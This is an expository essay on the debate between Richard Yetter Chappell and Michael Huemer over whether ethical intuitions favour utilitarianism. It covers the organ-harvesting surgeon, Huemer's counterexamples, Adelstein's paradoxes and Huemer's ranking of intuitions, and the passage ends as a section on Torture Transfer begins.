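# Richard Yetter Chappell and Michael Huemer on utilitarianism and ethical intuitions

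## The two philosophers and the record of their debate

Richard Yetter Chappell and Michael Huemer are academic philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Huemer rejects utilitarianism because it clashes with many strong and widely shared moral intuitions. Chappell thinks that our intuitions, once we have thought them through, favour utilitarianism or something close to it. Their direct exchange consists of three blog posts, the latest from May 2022, and one video debate.

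Chappell is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Miami. He began his blog *Philosophy, et cetera* as a second-year undergraduate and had written over 2,000 posts there when he announced, in *Moving to Substack* (2022), that he was leaving it for a newsletter, *Good Thoughts*. In 2021 he became lead editor of utilitarianism.net, an online textbook. His review of that year, reposted by Philosophy News as *2021 in review*, mentions the chapters he completed for the site on population ethics and well-being, and a new one on the basic arguments for utilitarianism. He also wrote a printed textbook with Darius Meissner and William MacAskill, *An Introduction to Utilitarianism*, published in 2025 and reviewed by Weber (2025).

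Huemer is a professor of philosophy at the University of Colorado Boulder and writes the blog *Fake Noûs*. His books, listed in the EA Forum's entry *Michael Huemer*, cover subjects including political authority, infinity and the ethics of eating meat. Two of them bear on the dispute with Chappell. *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) defends a theory of how we know moral truths, and *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* (2021) is an introduction to philosophy with a chapter on utilitarianism. The economist Bryan Caplan, who discussed the later book chapter by chapter on Econlib, quotes a passage from it in which Huemer calls utilitarianism "not a crazy view" and says he grows more sympathetic to it with time.

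### Utilitarianism and deontology

Suppose someone can spend money on either a good dinner or medicine for a stranger abroad, and the medicine would do more good. A utilitarian thinks they should buy the medicine, even though the recipient is a stranger, because everyone's well-being counts equally. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that what we should do depends on how good the outcomes are. Consequentialists can disagree about what makes an outcome good. For example, someone who thinks equality is valuable in itself, apart from its effects on well-being, can be a consequentialist without being a utilitarian.

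Deontology is the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they bring about the better outcome. The stock example is called Transplant in *Objections to Utilitarianism*, a chapter on the site Chappell edits. Five patients will soon die without new organs, and a surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and using that patient's organs. Most deontologists say that the surgeon must not do this. A rule against harming people in certain ways, even to prevent greater harm to others, is called a deontic constraint. Some deontologists think the constraint holds whatever the stakes. Moderate deontologists think it gives way when enough is at stake, so that killing one person might be permissible to save a million.

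Neither side has the support of most philosophers. According to a reader's comment under Chappell's *New substack on utilitarian ethics* (2022), the PhilPapers survey of philosophers found that 31% accept or lean toward consequentialism, 32% toward deontology, and 37% toward virtue ethics. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, plays almost no part in this dispute.

In *Should We Maximize Utility?*, a debate in book form, Lenman and Bramble (2025) list several objections to utilitarianism, including that it demands too much, alienates people from their own lives, gives little practical guidance, and has intuitively repugnant results. Huemer and Chappell argue mainly about the last of these. To understand their disagreement, one needs to know what an intuition is supposed to be and why anyone would treat one as evidence.

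### Intuitions as evidence

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, a blog version of a paper he published in 2008, Huemer defines an intuition as an "initial, intellectual appearance". Something seems to be the case when we think about it, without our having concluded it from an argument. Ethical intuitions are those about what is good, bad, right or wrong. For example, torturing another being just for fun seems wrong before anyone has offered a reason.

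Huemer justifies trusting moral intuitions by a general principle about evidence, which he calls phenomenal conservatism and sets out in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his 2005 book. If something seems to be so, we may reasonably believe that it is, as long as nothing counts against it. We rely on this principle whenever we look at a table and conclude that there is a table. Huemer thinks that intuitions stand to moral facts roughly as sensory experiences stand to physical facts. The facts do not depend on the experiences, but the experiences tend to match them and are how we learn about them. Learning that an intuition comes from self-interest or the habits of one's own culture, for example, can cast doubt on it, just as learning about a trick of the light can cast doubt on what one sees.

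Ethical intuitionism holds that there are objective moral truths and that we know them ultimately through intuition. It is a theory of what moral truths are and how we know them, while utilitarianism is a theory of what we should do, so a person can hold both. Caplan made this point on Econlib in July 2021 and added that he thought Huemer would agree. Huemer does, and cites Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher who was both an intuitionist and a utilitarian.

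In *Revisionary Intuitionism* Huemer goes further and says that intuitionism is more favorable to utilitarianism than any rival theory of what morality is. He argues this by considering each rival. Cultural relativists take moral truth to be relative to a society, so they should embrace their own society's norms, and no actual society has utilitarian norms. Subjectivists hold that moral facts consist in people's attitudes, but most people's attitudes are far from utilitarian, and a subjectivist has no reason to revise them. Expressivists, who think that moral statements express feelings, could not sincerely assert utilitarianism unless they had the unusual feelings to go with it. Error theorists hold that all ethical theories, including utilitarianism, are false. Ethical naturalists could be utilitarians, but Huemer thinks this is only because their view is compatible with any ethics.

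An intuitionist is in a different position, because intuitionism holds that most people's attitudes may miss the moral truth and that some intuitions may be good enough to correct others. Naturalists would want more than the one sentence Huemer gives them. Still, the argument makes clear that, on his own view, nothing in his theory of moral knowledge rules out utilitarianism, and his case against it has to come from the particular intuitions we have.

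In a chapter for the collection *Arguments for Liberty*, part of which Econlib reprinted, Huemer accuses consequentialists of scoffing at intuition while forming their ethical beliefs as intuitionists do, by believing what seems right to them until they find grounds for doubt. Whether or not this is fair to consequentialists in general, it does not fit Chappell, who appeals to intuition openly and at every stage. In *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), his first reply to Huemer, Chappell objects that deontology violates our deepest intuitions about what matters. He can make this objection without accepting all of Huemer's theory of moral knowledge, because both men count intuitions as evidence.

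Chappell and Huemer disagree about which intuitions should count for most. Case intuitions are about what it would be right or wrong to do in a particular situation. For example, it seems wrong for the surgeon in Transplant to kill. Other intuitions are more abstract. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then it seems that the first must be better than the third. Huemer calls this a formal intuition because it constrains moral theories without itself judging anything good or bad. Chappell relies heavily on intuitions that fall between these two kinds, which have moral content but aren't about a particular situation, such as the intuition that innocent people's lives matter more than promises.

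Reflective equilibrium, the phrase in Chappell's title, is a method of adjusting moral principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but who also judges it right to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, has to revise one of the two beliefs, and will probably qualify the principle. The method does not require this, and the person could instead keep the principle and decide that the judgement about the murderer was mistaken. Utilitarians often recommend this second kind of revision, and much of the dispute between Chappell and Huemer is about when it is reasonable.

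### The exchange in order

Huemer's post "Why I Am Not a Utilitarian" came first. Its exact date is uncertain, but it was online by 22 January 2022, when Chappell quoted from it. The fullest quotations are in *All My Writings On Utilitarianism* by Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. Huemer lists cases in which utilitarianism seems to give the wrong answer, including the organ-harvesting surgeon, and poses a dilemma for anyone unmoved by the list. If utilitarians reject intuition as a source of justified belief, he argues, they have no reason left to think that enjoyment is better than suffering, or that we should care about anyone but ourselves. If they accept it, they should, at least at first sight, accept the cases as counterexamples. Huemer concludes that there are so many counterexamples that it is hard to see how utilitarianism could be justified overall.

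The dilemma is a good argument against a utilitarian who claims to do without intuitions. Only its second half applies to Chappell, and the words "at least at first sight" in that half leave room for a utilitarian to argue that other intuitions outweigh the ones about cases.

Chappell argues just this in his reply of 22 January, though he offers only a sketch and says the full argument would take "a book or three". He first argues that the clash between utilitarianism and our intuitions about cases is shallow, because a utilitarian can explain most of what troubles us in them. He then lists implications of deontology that he finds harder to accept than anything in Huemer's post. He concludes that "something close to" utilitarianism is the most intuitive moral theory. He repeats the qualification in his later post, so the view he defends against Huemer may not be utilitarianism in its strictest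 form.

Adelstein had written his own, longer answer, a series that took up Huemer's cases one by one. He also interviewed philosophers on his YouTube channel. *Is Utilitarianism the Only Good Ethical Theory?*, an episode of the podcast Walden Pod with Adelstein as the guest, introduces him as "of Deliberation Under Ideal Conditions", and an entry at Monash University, *Deliberation Under Ideal Conditions* (2022), shows that interviews under this name had begun by 25 February 2022. Adelstein invited Chappell and Huemer to debate the matter on the channel. The debate probably took place that spring, and no later than 1 May, when Chappell published an account of it in *Utilitarianism Debate with Michael Huemer* (2022).

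Chappell calls the discussion "fun and wide-ranging" and, instead of summarising it, picks out two themes that seemed central to him. One is which intuitions deserve the most weight. The other is what follows from calling an act wrong, and whether he and Huemer mean the same thing by the word. Five days later he moved to *Good Thoughts*, and on 9 May he pointed readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, to the debate and his reflections on it.

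### After May 2022

There is no known later exchange between the two men, and no known written reply by Huemer to either of Chappell's posts. A reply could still exist among the years of posts on *Fake Noûs*, or in a comment thread. Huemer and Fileva (2026), who share the blog, published a dozen posts between 16 May and 1 August 2026, mostly on politics and living well, and none of the titles mentions Chappell or utilitarianism.

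Each has gone on talking to Adelstein separately. *Chat With Richard Chappell* is a conversation about a book Chappell was then writing, and *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism, Part 1* is Caplan's commentary on an exchange between Adelstein and Huemer about insect suffering. Chappell has also kept working on one of the arguments from his January reply, a "new paradox of deontology", which is listed among the year's posts in *Good Thoughts (substack) 2022 review*. The closest thing to a continuation on Huemer's blog is a comment under *Revisionary Intuitionism* in which a reader recommends an essay by Chappell on the organ-harvesting case. Huemer does not seem to have answered it. The two are evidently on friendly terms, since Huemer includes *Good Thoughts* in the short list of publications he recommends on his blog, along with Adelstein's newsletter.

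### Whose account it is

Huemer's post and Chappell's January reply present each man's case in his own words. Neither the recording nor a transcript of their debate has turned up, and the main written account, *Utilitarianism Debate with Michael Huemer*, is by Chappell. The host, Adelstein, is not a neutral check on that account, since he largely agrees with Chappell's assessment in a comment under it and adds further arguments for the utilitarian side.

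Chappell also attributes some views to Huemer more firmly than others. He says outright that Huemer's main response, when intuitions clashed, was that intuitions about cases are on much firmer footing than intuitions about general principles. He is more tentative about the meaning of "wrong". He "got the impression" that Huemer first forms an intuition that an act is wrong and then infers that we have decisive reason not to do it, and he suggests only that Huemer may take wrongness to be indefinable.

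Even the firmer report needs some care, because Huemer makes a more modest claim about cases and principles in the passages of "Why I Am Not a Utilitarian" that Adelstein quotes. He says that utilitarian intuitions are not obviously more abstract or general than deontological ones, since each theory can draw on both general and specific intuitions. And in *Revisionary Intuitionism* he singles out formal intuitions as especially reliable, such as the one about "better than", which don't involve cases. He may have gone further in conversation than in print, or Chappell may have compressed a more guarded remark.

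## Huemer's counterexamples and the organ-harvesting case

Written out in steps, Huemer's dilemma in "Why I Am Not a Utilitarian" goes like this:

1. Either ethical intuitions can justify moral beliefs, or they can't.
2. If they can't, a utilitarian has no grounds for ranking enjoyment above suffering, for trying to do more good, or for caring about other people.
3. If they can, then whenever utilitarianism recommends something that seems wrong, we have some evidence that utilitarianism is false.
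4. Utilitarianism recommends many things that seem wrong, and the intuitions against them are strong and widespread.
5. So utilitarianism is hard to justify, whether or not intuitions are evidence.

Premise 2 would fail if someone could establish utilitarianism without any intuitions, for example from the meaning of the word "good". Chappell doesn't try to do this, so he and Huemer disagree about how much the cases used to support premise 4 prove.

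Huemer also says what he would accept as a defence of utilitarianism, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes. The utilitarian has to go through the cases one at a time and show that each intuition leads to incoherence or paradox, responds to something everyone agrees is morally irrelevant, or comes from an unreliable source that doesn't also produce the standard utilitarian intuitions. Huemer thinks we should default to deontology until someone has done this for every case. His standard is arguably too demanding, since a theory could keep a few counterintuitive results and still do better than its rivals, but it can be used to judge how much each reply achieves.

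### The eight cases

Huemer gives eight cases:

- The surgeon in Transplant could kill one patient to save five.
- A sheriff could prevent riots by framing an innocent person for a crime.
- You promised a dying friend that his fortune would go to his son, but you could do more good by lying about his wishes and sending it to charity.
- A broadcasting machine has trapped a man and is torturing him. Freeing him would interrupt a sports match that a very large audience is enjoying.
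- You can give a cookie to the serial killer Ted Bundy or to Mother Teresa, and Bundy would enjoy it slightly more.
- So many Nazis would enjoy seeing an innocent Jewish person tortured that their total pleasure would exceed the victim's suffering.
- A professor gives away half of a modest income but could have become a rich lawyer and saved about 50 more lives a year. A janitor who can't afford to give any more than he does murders about 20 people a year for fun. Huemer says that, for a utilitarian, the professor is behaving far worse.
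- John gives Sue a cookie that he would have enjoyed slightly more than she does, which Huemer says utilitarianism counts as immoral.

Some of these cases are easier for Chappell than others. In *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014), he made an exception for cases of sadistic mobs, saying they show that we should reject hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. A utilitarian can reject hedonism by holding that enjoying someone's torture doesn't make one's life go better. The Nazis' pleasure then counts for nothing, however many Nazis there are. Bundy's cookie is different because it is a harmless pleasure. Someone who wants Mother Teresa to have it because she deserves it more has probably given up utilitarianism, though they could still be a consequentialist who thinks outcomes are better when people get what they deserve.

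Adelstein defends the utilitarian answer about what to do in every case. On the sports match, he argues that one person's torture is less bad than two people each suffering shocks 90% as painful. That is less bad than four people suffering slightly milder shocks, and so on until a huge number of people suffer shocks that barely hurt. He thinks enough enjoyment of football could outweigh those barely painful shocks, so it could outweigh the torture too. The argument works only if "better than" is transitive, which Huemer accepts. It shows at most that some number of viewers would be enough. Huemer could reply that utilitarians set the number far too low, but Adelstein answers that nobody should trust their intuitions about the exact figure.

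In the case of the professor and the janitor, Adelstein agrees that the janitor is the worse person and says only that the professor's choice is worse. This is a good reply because Huemer asks which *person* is morally worse. It is less clear that the same distinction helps with the surgeon.

### Chappell on the surgeon

Huemer doesn't say what happens after the killing in his organ-harvesting case. If the public found out, people would avoid hospitals and some would die, so a utilitarian could easily condemn the killing. Philosophers therefore add stipulations to remove every later bad effect, leaving only one death to weigh against five. *Counterintuitive intuitions*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, uses Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's version from the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which the recipients will emerge healthy and the source of the organs will remain secret.

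Chappell's first reply is that these stipulations describe a reckless surgeon. He published it in *Counterexamples to Consequentialism* (2012) and quoted the passage in answer to Huemer ten years later. Killing patients for their organs usually ends in disaster, and a surgeon would almost never have good grounds for thinking that this time it won't. Suppose, for illustration, that exposure would frighten enough people away from hospitals to cause 1,000 deaths. The operation saves four lives on balance, so if the risk of exposure is above 0.4%, the expected deaths outnumber the lives saved. A surgeon who goes ahead anyway and isn't caught was lucky, and a utilitarian can condemn the recklessness.

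Chappell's next reply draws on R. M. Hare, a British philosopher who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. Hare thought we should use utilitarianism to choose the best rules and habits to live by, then mostly follow them in daily life without calculating. People who are willing to kill whenever it seems likely to save more lives will make terrible mistakes, so a utilitarian should want surgeons who refuse to consider it. In *Utilitarianism Debate with Michael Huemer*, Chappell applies this to the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path. He thinks our reaction against pushing may really be a reaction to the kind of person who would do it, or to how they make decisions.

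He also thinks the one victim is more vivid to us than the five. We picture the surgeon cutting into a healthy patient, but think of the five only as a number. In *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium*, he suggests imagining the lives of the five in detail and guarding against favouring the way things already are.

Finally, Chappell considers what to say if the voice of God assured the surgeon that the killing would save the most lives and have no unintended results. He calls this "a bitter pill to swallow", but on reflection he endorses the killing. He grants that anyone who finds the act clearly wrong even with perfect assurance finds utilitarianism counterintuitive here, but adds that they would then have to ask whether deontology has implications they find even harder to accept.

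### Is the intuition about the act?

According to Chappell, Huemer answered that in such cases the act itself seems wrong, in addition to the person or the decision procedure seeming bad. Chappell doubts that there is clearly a further intuition about the act. Huemer evidently has one, and it matters a good deal to him. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, he sets out what he considers the most reasonable case for utilitarianism, then says that on some days he feels sympathetic to it, "before I remember things like the organ harvesting doctor".

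A surgeon who is certain of a good result is not reckless, so Chappell's first reply doesn't apply to him directly. Chappell can still say, as he did in 2014, that stipulating a good result predictably fails to undo our aversion to irresponsible behaviour. But his first reply was that the intuition is correct about a reckless surgeon. He would now be saying that it is a mistake, which we make because we can't stop imagining ordinary surgeons.

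The surgeon's character is still open to criticism, since someone who can calmly cut up a healthy patient is frightening even if he is right about the results. But suppose a surgeon considering the same act is kind, hates the idea, and asks a colleague what she should do. If it seems that the colleague should tell her not to kill the patient, then the intuition is about the act rather than the surgeon's character. Huemer also asks what you should do, although, as Adelstein complains, his word "murder" prejudges the answer.

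Readers of Chappell's blog gave informal evidence on this. In *Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013), Chappell discussed a case by the philosopher Julian Savulescu that he considered a purer test than the surgeon case. An epidemic leaves people unconscious, and only one in six will recover. Doctors can identify those who would recover and extract enough antibodies from each to save five others, but the extraction kills the donor. Chappell thought extraction was clearly the better policy. Anyone voting before the epidemic would raise their chance of survival from one in six to five in six by supporting it.

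Some readers disagreed. One would not kill a single patient to save five, but would kill a billion to save five billion. Another thought extraction wrong for anyone who hadn't agreed to it, even if it would have been irrational not to agree. These are only a few commenters on a philosophy blog, but they objected to killing people, or to using them without their consent, rather than to anybody's recklessness or cruelty. So at least some people seem to have the further intuition that Chappell doubts.

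That leaves vividness as the main explanation of why the intuition might be mistaken. Huemer would accept this explanation only if vividness didn't also produce the intuitions that utilitarians rely on. But utilitarians often appeal to the intuition that it is seriously wrong not to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, and the child's plight is vivid too. A utilitarian could reply that vividness helps us in the pond case, by making us notice someone who matters, and misleads us in the surgeon's case, by making us overlook five people who matter just as much. That may well be right, but it assumes that what matters in the surgeon's case is how many people live, and the two sides disagree about that.

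### From an accident to a killing

In a later essay, Chappell works up to the surgeon's case from a choice that seems easy, changing it a little at a time. He first compares two worlds. In one, five patients die for lack of organs and a passer-by lives. In the other, the passer-by's head falls off by pure chance outside the surgery, and the doctor uses his organs to save the five. Chappell thinks we should prefer the second world. A deontologist can agree, because nobody kills anybody in either.

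God then offers you two buttons, one for each world, and will wipe your memory afterwards. Chappell thinks you should press the button for the better world, and says that this isn't killing anyone, only choosing a world in which an accident happens. That claim is questionable. Many deontologists would call pressing the button an unusual method of killing, since you know that the passer-by will die if you press it and live if you don't, and you press it because his organs will save the others.

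Chappell next explains that the head comes off because a freak wind fixes a razor-sharp wire at neck height. This changes nothing important. In the last step, God gives you the wire instead of the buttons. If you throw it in a dumpster, the passer-by lives, and if you fix it across his path, he dies and the five live. Chappell sees no relevant reason to change your choice, so he concludes that you should kill the passer-by.

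He expects the objection that killing makes all the difference, and answers that how the death comes about is a detail and that nothing changes for the six people whose lives are at stake. But a deontic constraint is a rule about what an agent may do, so a deontologist has no reason to agree that only the six people's stakes count. Someone sure that it's wrong to string a wire across a path to behead a stranger can also work through the steps in reverse and conclude that pressing the button was wrong.

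The sequence does create a difficulty for deontologists who would press the button but not fix the wire. They can't explain the difference by appealing to recklessness or cruelty, because the agent has the same knowledge and motive both times. They have to base it entirely on how the choice physically leads to the death. Chappell says another professor told him that the sequence persuades many undergraduates that the utilitarian answer is more defensible than they had realised, which is a more modest result than persuading them that it is right.

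### Adelstein's paradoxes

Adelstein has done more than Chappell to provide the kind of defence Huemer asked for, by arguing that the intuitions against killing lead to paradox. In one argument from his reply, written under the name Bentham's Bulldog, he imagines 100 rings of morally perfect people, with one person in the innermost ring, five in the next, 25 in the next, and so on. Each person can either kill one innocent person or pass the same choice to five people in the next ring out, except that those in the last ring can only kill. Adelstein argues that if it's wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings, it must be wrong to kill one just to avoid giving five perfect people a choice. So everyone before the last ring passes the choice outwards, and the last ring commits about 1.6 × 10⁶⁹ killings, when a single killing by the person in the innermost ring would have prevented them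 all.

A moderate deontologist can avoid this. Suppose they think that one should kill an innocent person if it prevents at least a million killings. Someone nine rings from the edge would then kill one person, because passing the choice on would lead to 5⁹ killings, nearly two million. Under this rule, no one's choice leads to more than 5⁸ killings, or 390,625. The result is still strange, because with 99 rings instead of 100, the rule leads to 390,625 killings when one would have been enough. The moderate also has to deny Adelstein's principle that giving perfect people an extra option can't make things worse.

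Huemer later published a guest post by Adelstein (2024) on the footbridge case, *For Pushing Large Men Off Bridges*. Unlike the surgeon case, this one involves no doctor or hospital, so a worry about trust in medicine can't explain why pushing seems wrong. Adelstein also stipulates that the pusher would get away with it and that wider trust in society wouldn't suffer.

One of Adelstein's arguments starts from the plausible principle that you should undo a wrong act if you can do so before it has any effect. Suppose you have pushed the man but can still pull him back up before the train arrives, in which case it will hit the five. Adelstein thinks pulling him back would be wrong, and concludes that pushing him wasn't. A deontologist could reply that you should pull him back. To block this reply, Adelstein adds that the falling man also lands on a button that launches the five to safety. Undoing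 the push would then put the five back on the track, which seems clearly wrong. But a deontologist can say this is wrong because the five are now safe and putting them back would be killing them. The push may still have been wrong, since undoing a wrong sometimes requires committing a worse one.

Adelstein's argument from suitcases is harder to answer. Six people are inside suitcases, one on the bridge and five on the track, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the top suitcase lowers each person's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6, so all six would want you to push it. Adelstein supports this with a borrowed case that adds a second track and bridge, with six suitcases of sand in the same positions. Each of six buttons moves one person to the matching place on the sand track, where the top suitcase will fall and stop the train. Pressing a person's button cuts that person's risk to 1/6 and affects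 nobody else, so each press seems fine. Pressing all six moves everyone to the second track, where whoever is on the bridge will fall.

Huemer's list of especially reliable intuitions in *Revisionary Intuitionism* includes a principle that supports Adelstein here. If one act is permissible, and a second is permissible given that you do the first, then it is permissible to do both. Someone who accepts this principle and allows each press in turn must allow all six.

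Huemer could accept this and still refuse to push the man in the original case. That man is in no danger unless someone pushes him, so he has no reason to want the push, while everyone in the suitcases does. Adelstein replies with a variation he credits to the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk. In it, the six will climb out of their suitcases at one o'clock, and pushing at noon would be worse for all of them than waiting until one, perhaps because the person on top would scream for an hour. A deontologist who allows the push only while nobody knows who is on top must allow it at noon and forbid it at one, even though the later push would be better for everyone. They can say that by one o'clock a particular man on the bridge can object, but he too would have been better off with the later push.

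## Which intuitions should carry more weight

Adelstein argues that we should give up our strong reaction to the footbridge case because it conflicts with principles that also seem true. Someone could just as well keep the reaction and give up one of the principles. Chappell and Huemer faced this choice in their debate and, according to Chappell, made it in opposite ways.

According to *Utilitarianism Debate with Michael Huemer*, Huemer trusts intuitions about cases much more than intuitions about general principles. Chappell is most confident in intuitions about what is worth caring about. He isn't particularly attached to his own intuition that it's wrong to push the man off the footbridge. He thinks that case intuitions, taken at face value, are "an unprincipled mess", and that we should try to keep their spirit while rejecting some of their verdicts.

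Chappell also thinks the cases themselves favour utilitarianism once we examine them closely. When he thinks about the footbridge for longer, it seems clear to him that we should prefer that one person die and five live, even allowing for whatever is especially bad about killing. It also seems clear to him that we should bring about the outcome we ought to prefer. Many deontologists would agree about the preference but reject the step from preferring an outcome to bringing it about. Someone who finds pushing wrong is unlikely to find that step obvious while picturing the push. Chappell may find it obvious because he already accepts it as a general principle.

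A reader of *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium* asked whether Chappell was doing more than expressing disbelief at deontologists' views, since they could do the same to his. He replied that deontologists usually talk about what is right or wrong, and that their claims sound much less plausible as claims about what is important. He granted that no argument will move someone who is happy with the restated claims, but said that people largely agree about what is bothersome. Huemer relies on the same kind of agreement when he says the intuitions against utilitarianism are widespread.

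Bentham's Bulldog quotes a passage in which Huemer argues that deontology can also rest on general intuitions, such as that individuals have rights and that we have a duty to keep promises. Utilitarianism, in turn, can rest on intuitions about cases, such as a child drowning in a shallow pond or a very selfish person harming others. If Huemer is right, a utilitarian can't win the argument just by showing that general intuitions are better than specific ones.

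### Four reasons for distrust

In the 2008 paper *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer sets out four reasons that sceptics give for distrusting moral intuitions, and he takes them all seriously.

Our intuitions conflict. Most people think it's seriously wrong to let a child drown in a pond, but not to refuse a donation that would save a distant child. They also think it doesn't matter morally how conspicuous someone's suffering is. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that conspicuousness explains why we react differently to the two children. If they're right, it's hard to keep all three intuitions.

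Culture affects intuitions too. Many societies have accepted slavery, polygamy or infanticide, and their members presumably didn't find these practices obviously wrong. Evolution probably shaped other intuitions, such as the one that we owe far more to our own children than to other people's. Believing that you must feed your children helps spread your genes whether or not you have that obligation. Our eyesight also evolved, but seeing tigers helped our ancestors only because there were tigers. Self-interest and strong feelings can bias us as well. For example, people may resist the idea that letting someone die is as bad as killing them because accepting it could mean giving away a lot of money.

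Huemer doesn't conclude that moral knowledge is impossible. These influences bias our intuitions in predictable directions, so we can check whether one of them would have produced a given intuition. He recommends distrusting intuitions that favour oneself, one's own society, or behaviour that would help spread one's genes, and looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together instead of relying on any single one.

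He illustrates the value of agreement with a detective who questions six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Two report the same number plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the matching number is probably right, since the probability of two witnesses giving the same wrong number by chance is about one in 145 million. Similarly, even if most of our moral intuitions were wrong, we might be able to identify the correct ones because they fit together.

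Agreement between witnesses adds evidence only if they haven't talked to each other. People share an evolutionary history, and often a culture, so they are more like witnesses who have talked. This weakens the evidence from both the widespread intuition about the organ-harvesting surgeon and the principles that many utilitarian philosophers find obvious.

### The ranking

Huemer then compares intuitions by how general they are. His term for case intuitions is "concrete".

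| Kind of intuition | Example | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Case | You must save the child in the pond | Bias from emotion, culture and evolution |
| Mid-level | Other things being equal, you should keep your promises | The same biases, and overlooked exceptions |
| Abstract | The right act is always the one with the best consequences | Overlooked exceptions |
| Formal | "Better than" is transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | Neither problem, in Huemer's view |

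Intuitions about cases are especially prone to bias because we have stronger feelings about specific acts than about abstract principles, and because culture and evolution mostly give us attitudes to specific kinds of behaviour, such as whom one may marry.

When we consider an abstract principle, we tend to think of typical examples and miss the exceptions. For instance, it seems that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first. But suppose two assassins shoot at the same man, and the bullet that arrives first kills him. If the assassin who fired it hadn't, the other bullet would have killed the man anyway. Most people give up the principle as soon as they hear this example.

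Huemer thinks formal intuitions are different. We have no obvious emotional or selfish reason to believe that "better than" is transitive, and we seem to see why it must be. When someone offers a counterexample, we call it a paradox rather than simply dropping the principle.

At least one principle on his list fails this test, namely that if it's wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, then it's wrong to do both. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009), Huemer describes a case that refutes it. Sam must cut the red and blue wires of a bomb simultaneously, and the bomb will explode if he cuts only one. It would be wrong to cut the red wire alone or the blue wire alone, but it's right to cut both. Huemer therefore adds a condition to the principle, so that if it's wrong to do A, and wrong to do B *given that one does A*, then it's wrong to do both. The repaired version is very plausible,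 but evidently we can overlook exceptions to formal principles too.

The ranking is awkward for both sides. Huemer offers the duty to keep promises as a general basis for deontology, but he also gives it as an example of a mid-level intuition, the kind with both problems. Chappell's intuition that innocent lives matter more than promises seems to be mid-level as well. But it does better on Huemer's other tests, since concern for strangers' lives doesn't favour oneself, one's own society or one's genes.

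### The case for utilitarianism

In the later blog version of *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer builds what he calls the most reasonable case for utilitarianism:

1. Some intuitions are much more reliable than others, especially the formal ones.
2. The most reliable intuitions all fit with utilitarianism.
3. Each of the leading alternatives conflicts with at least one of them.
4. Culture, evolution and other biases can explain the intuitions behind the alternatives, but not those behind utilitarianism.

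He considers this much better than dismissing intuitions altogether, as some utilitarians do. But formal intuitions can only rule theories out. As he says in the paper, they aren't enough to generate a substantive ethical theory. A utilitarian still needs an intuition with moral content, such as that everyone's suffering is bad. Step 4 is therefore important, but it's only partly convincing. Evolution would probably have made us think our own suffering and our children's is bad, whether or not it is. It's harder to see why evolution would have made us think strangers' suffering matters just as much. So the impartial part of utilitarianism survives this test better than the claim that suffering is bad.

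Adelstein also argues that utilitarians have often been right long before other people, citing Jeremy Bentham's support for legalising homosexuality in the late 1700s and John Stuart Mill's support for women's suffrage. This is decent evidence that utilitarians were right to distrust the customs of their time, but weaker evidence against deontic constraints, because someone could distrust the same customs without being a utilitarian. Huemer, for example, thinks we should reject almost all of conventional sexual morality because it shows signs of being shaped by strong feeling, local culture and evolution.

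### Is Huemer consistent?

The abstract of *Revisionary Intuitionism* recommends preferring abstract, formal intuitions to most intuitions about concrete situations. Lerner (2013) discusses Huemer's theory of intuition as one way of giving principles more weight than particular cases. In the debate, Huemer reportedly said almost the opposite.

The conflict is smaller if he was talking about substantive principles, such as the principle that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. That principle is about which acts are right, whereas a formal principle, such as the transitivity of "better than", doesn't imply that anything is good or bad. Huemer can consistently trust formal principles more than intuitions about cases, and intuitions about cases more than substantive principles. But the paper doesn't put cases "on much firmer footing" than substantive principles. It describes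 problems with both and recommends looking at what each intuition is about.

In 2021, Caplan accused Huemer of arguing from a general principle to the conclusion that we should stop buying factory-farmed meat. In a reply titled *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer said that philosophers should often start from particular cases and generalise, but that principles can sometimes correct our judgements about cases. For example, people who read a description of a woman named Linda may judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, but a proof from probability theory should change their minds.

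Huemer also said that we can see the truth of some principles directly, without generalising from cases, such as that 7 is larger than 5 and that suffering is bad, other things being equal. The claim about suffering is substantive, so he doesn't think we can see only formal principles this way. Chappell could therefore say that he directly sees that innocent lives matter more than promises. Huemer would need some reason to treat this claim differently, perhaps that we believe it only because we are thinking of ordinary promises.

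Chappell also objects that the reported rule defeats itself, because "Trust cases over general principles" is itself a general principle. If a particular conflict of intuitions seems to favour utilitarianism, Huemer should, by his own standard, judge that conflict on its merits rather than apply the rule.

This would be a serious problem if Huemer accepted the rule only because it sounds right, but he can support it with cases. Philosophers have proposed many attractive principles and then abandoned them because of counterexamples like the two assassins. One can coherently learn from such cases that cases are usually a better guide than principles. A rule learned this way can have exceptions, and Chappell is right that Huemer couldn't use it to dismiss a clear one. Chappell thinks the dispute over utilitarianism is an exception. Huemer evidently disagrees, because the killing still seems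 wrong to him when he considers the surgeon case on its merits.

### Torture Transfer

Huemer has also used formal principles to argue against deontology. *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* concerns what he calls Weak Deontology, the claim that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they produce a greater but comparable benefit for others. Both absolutists and moderate deontologists accept this claim.

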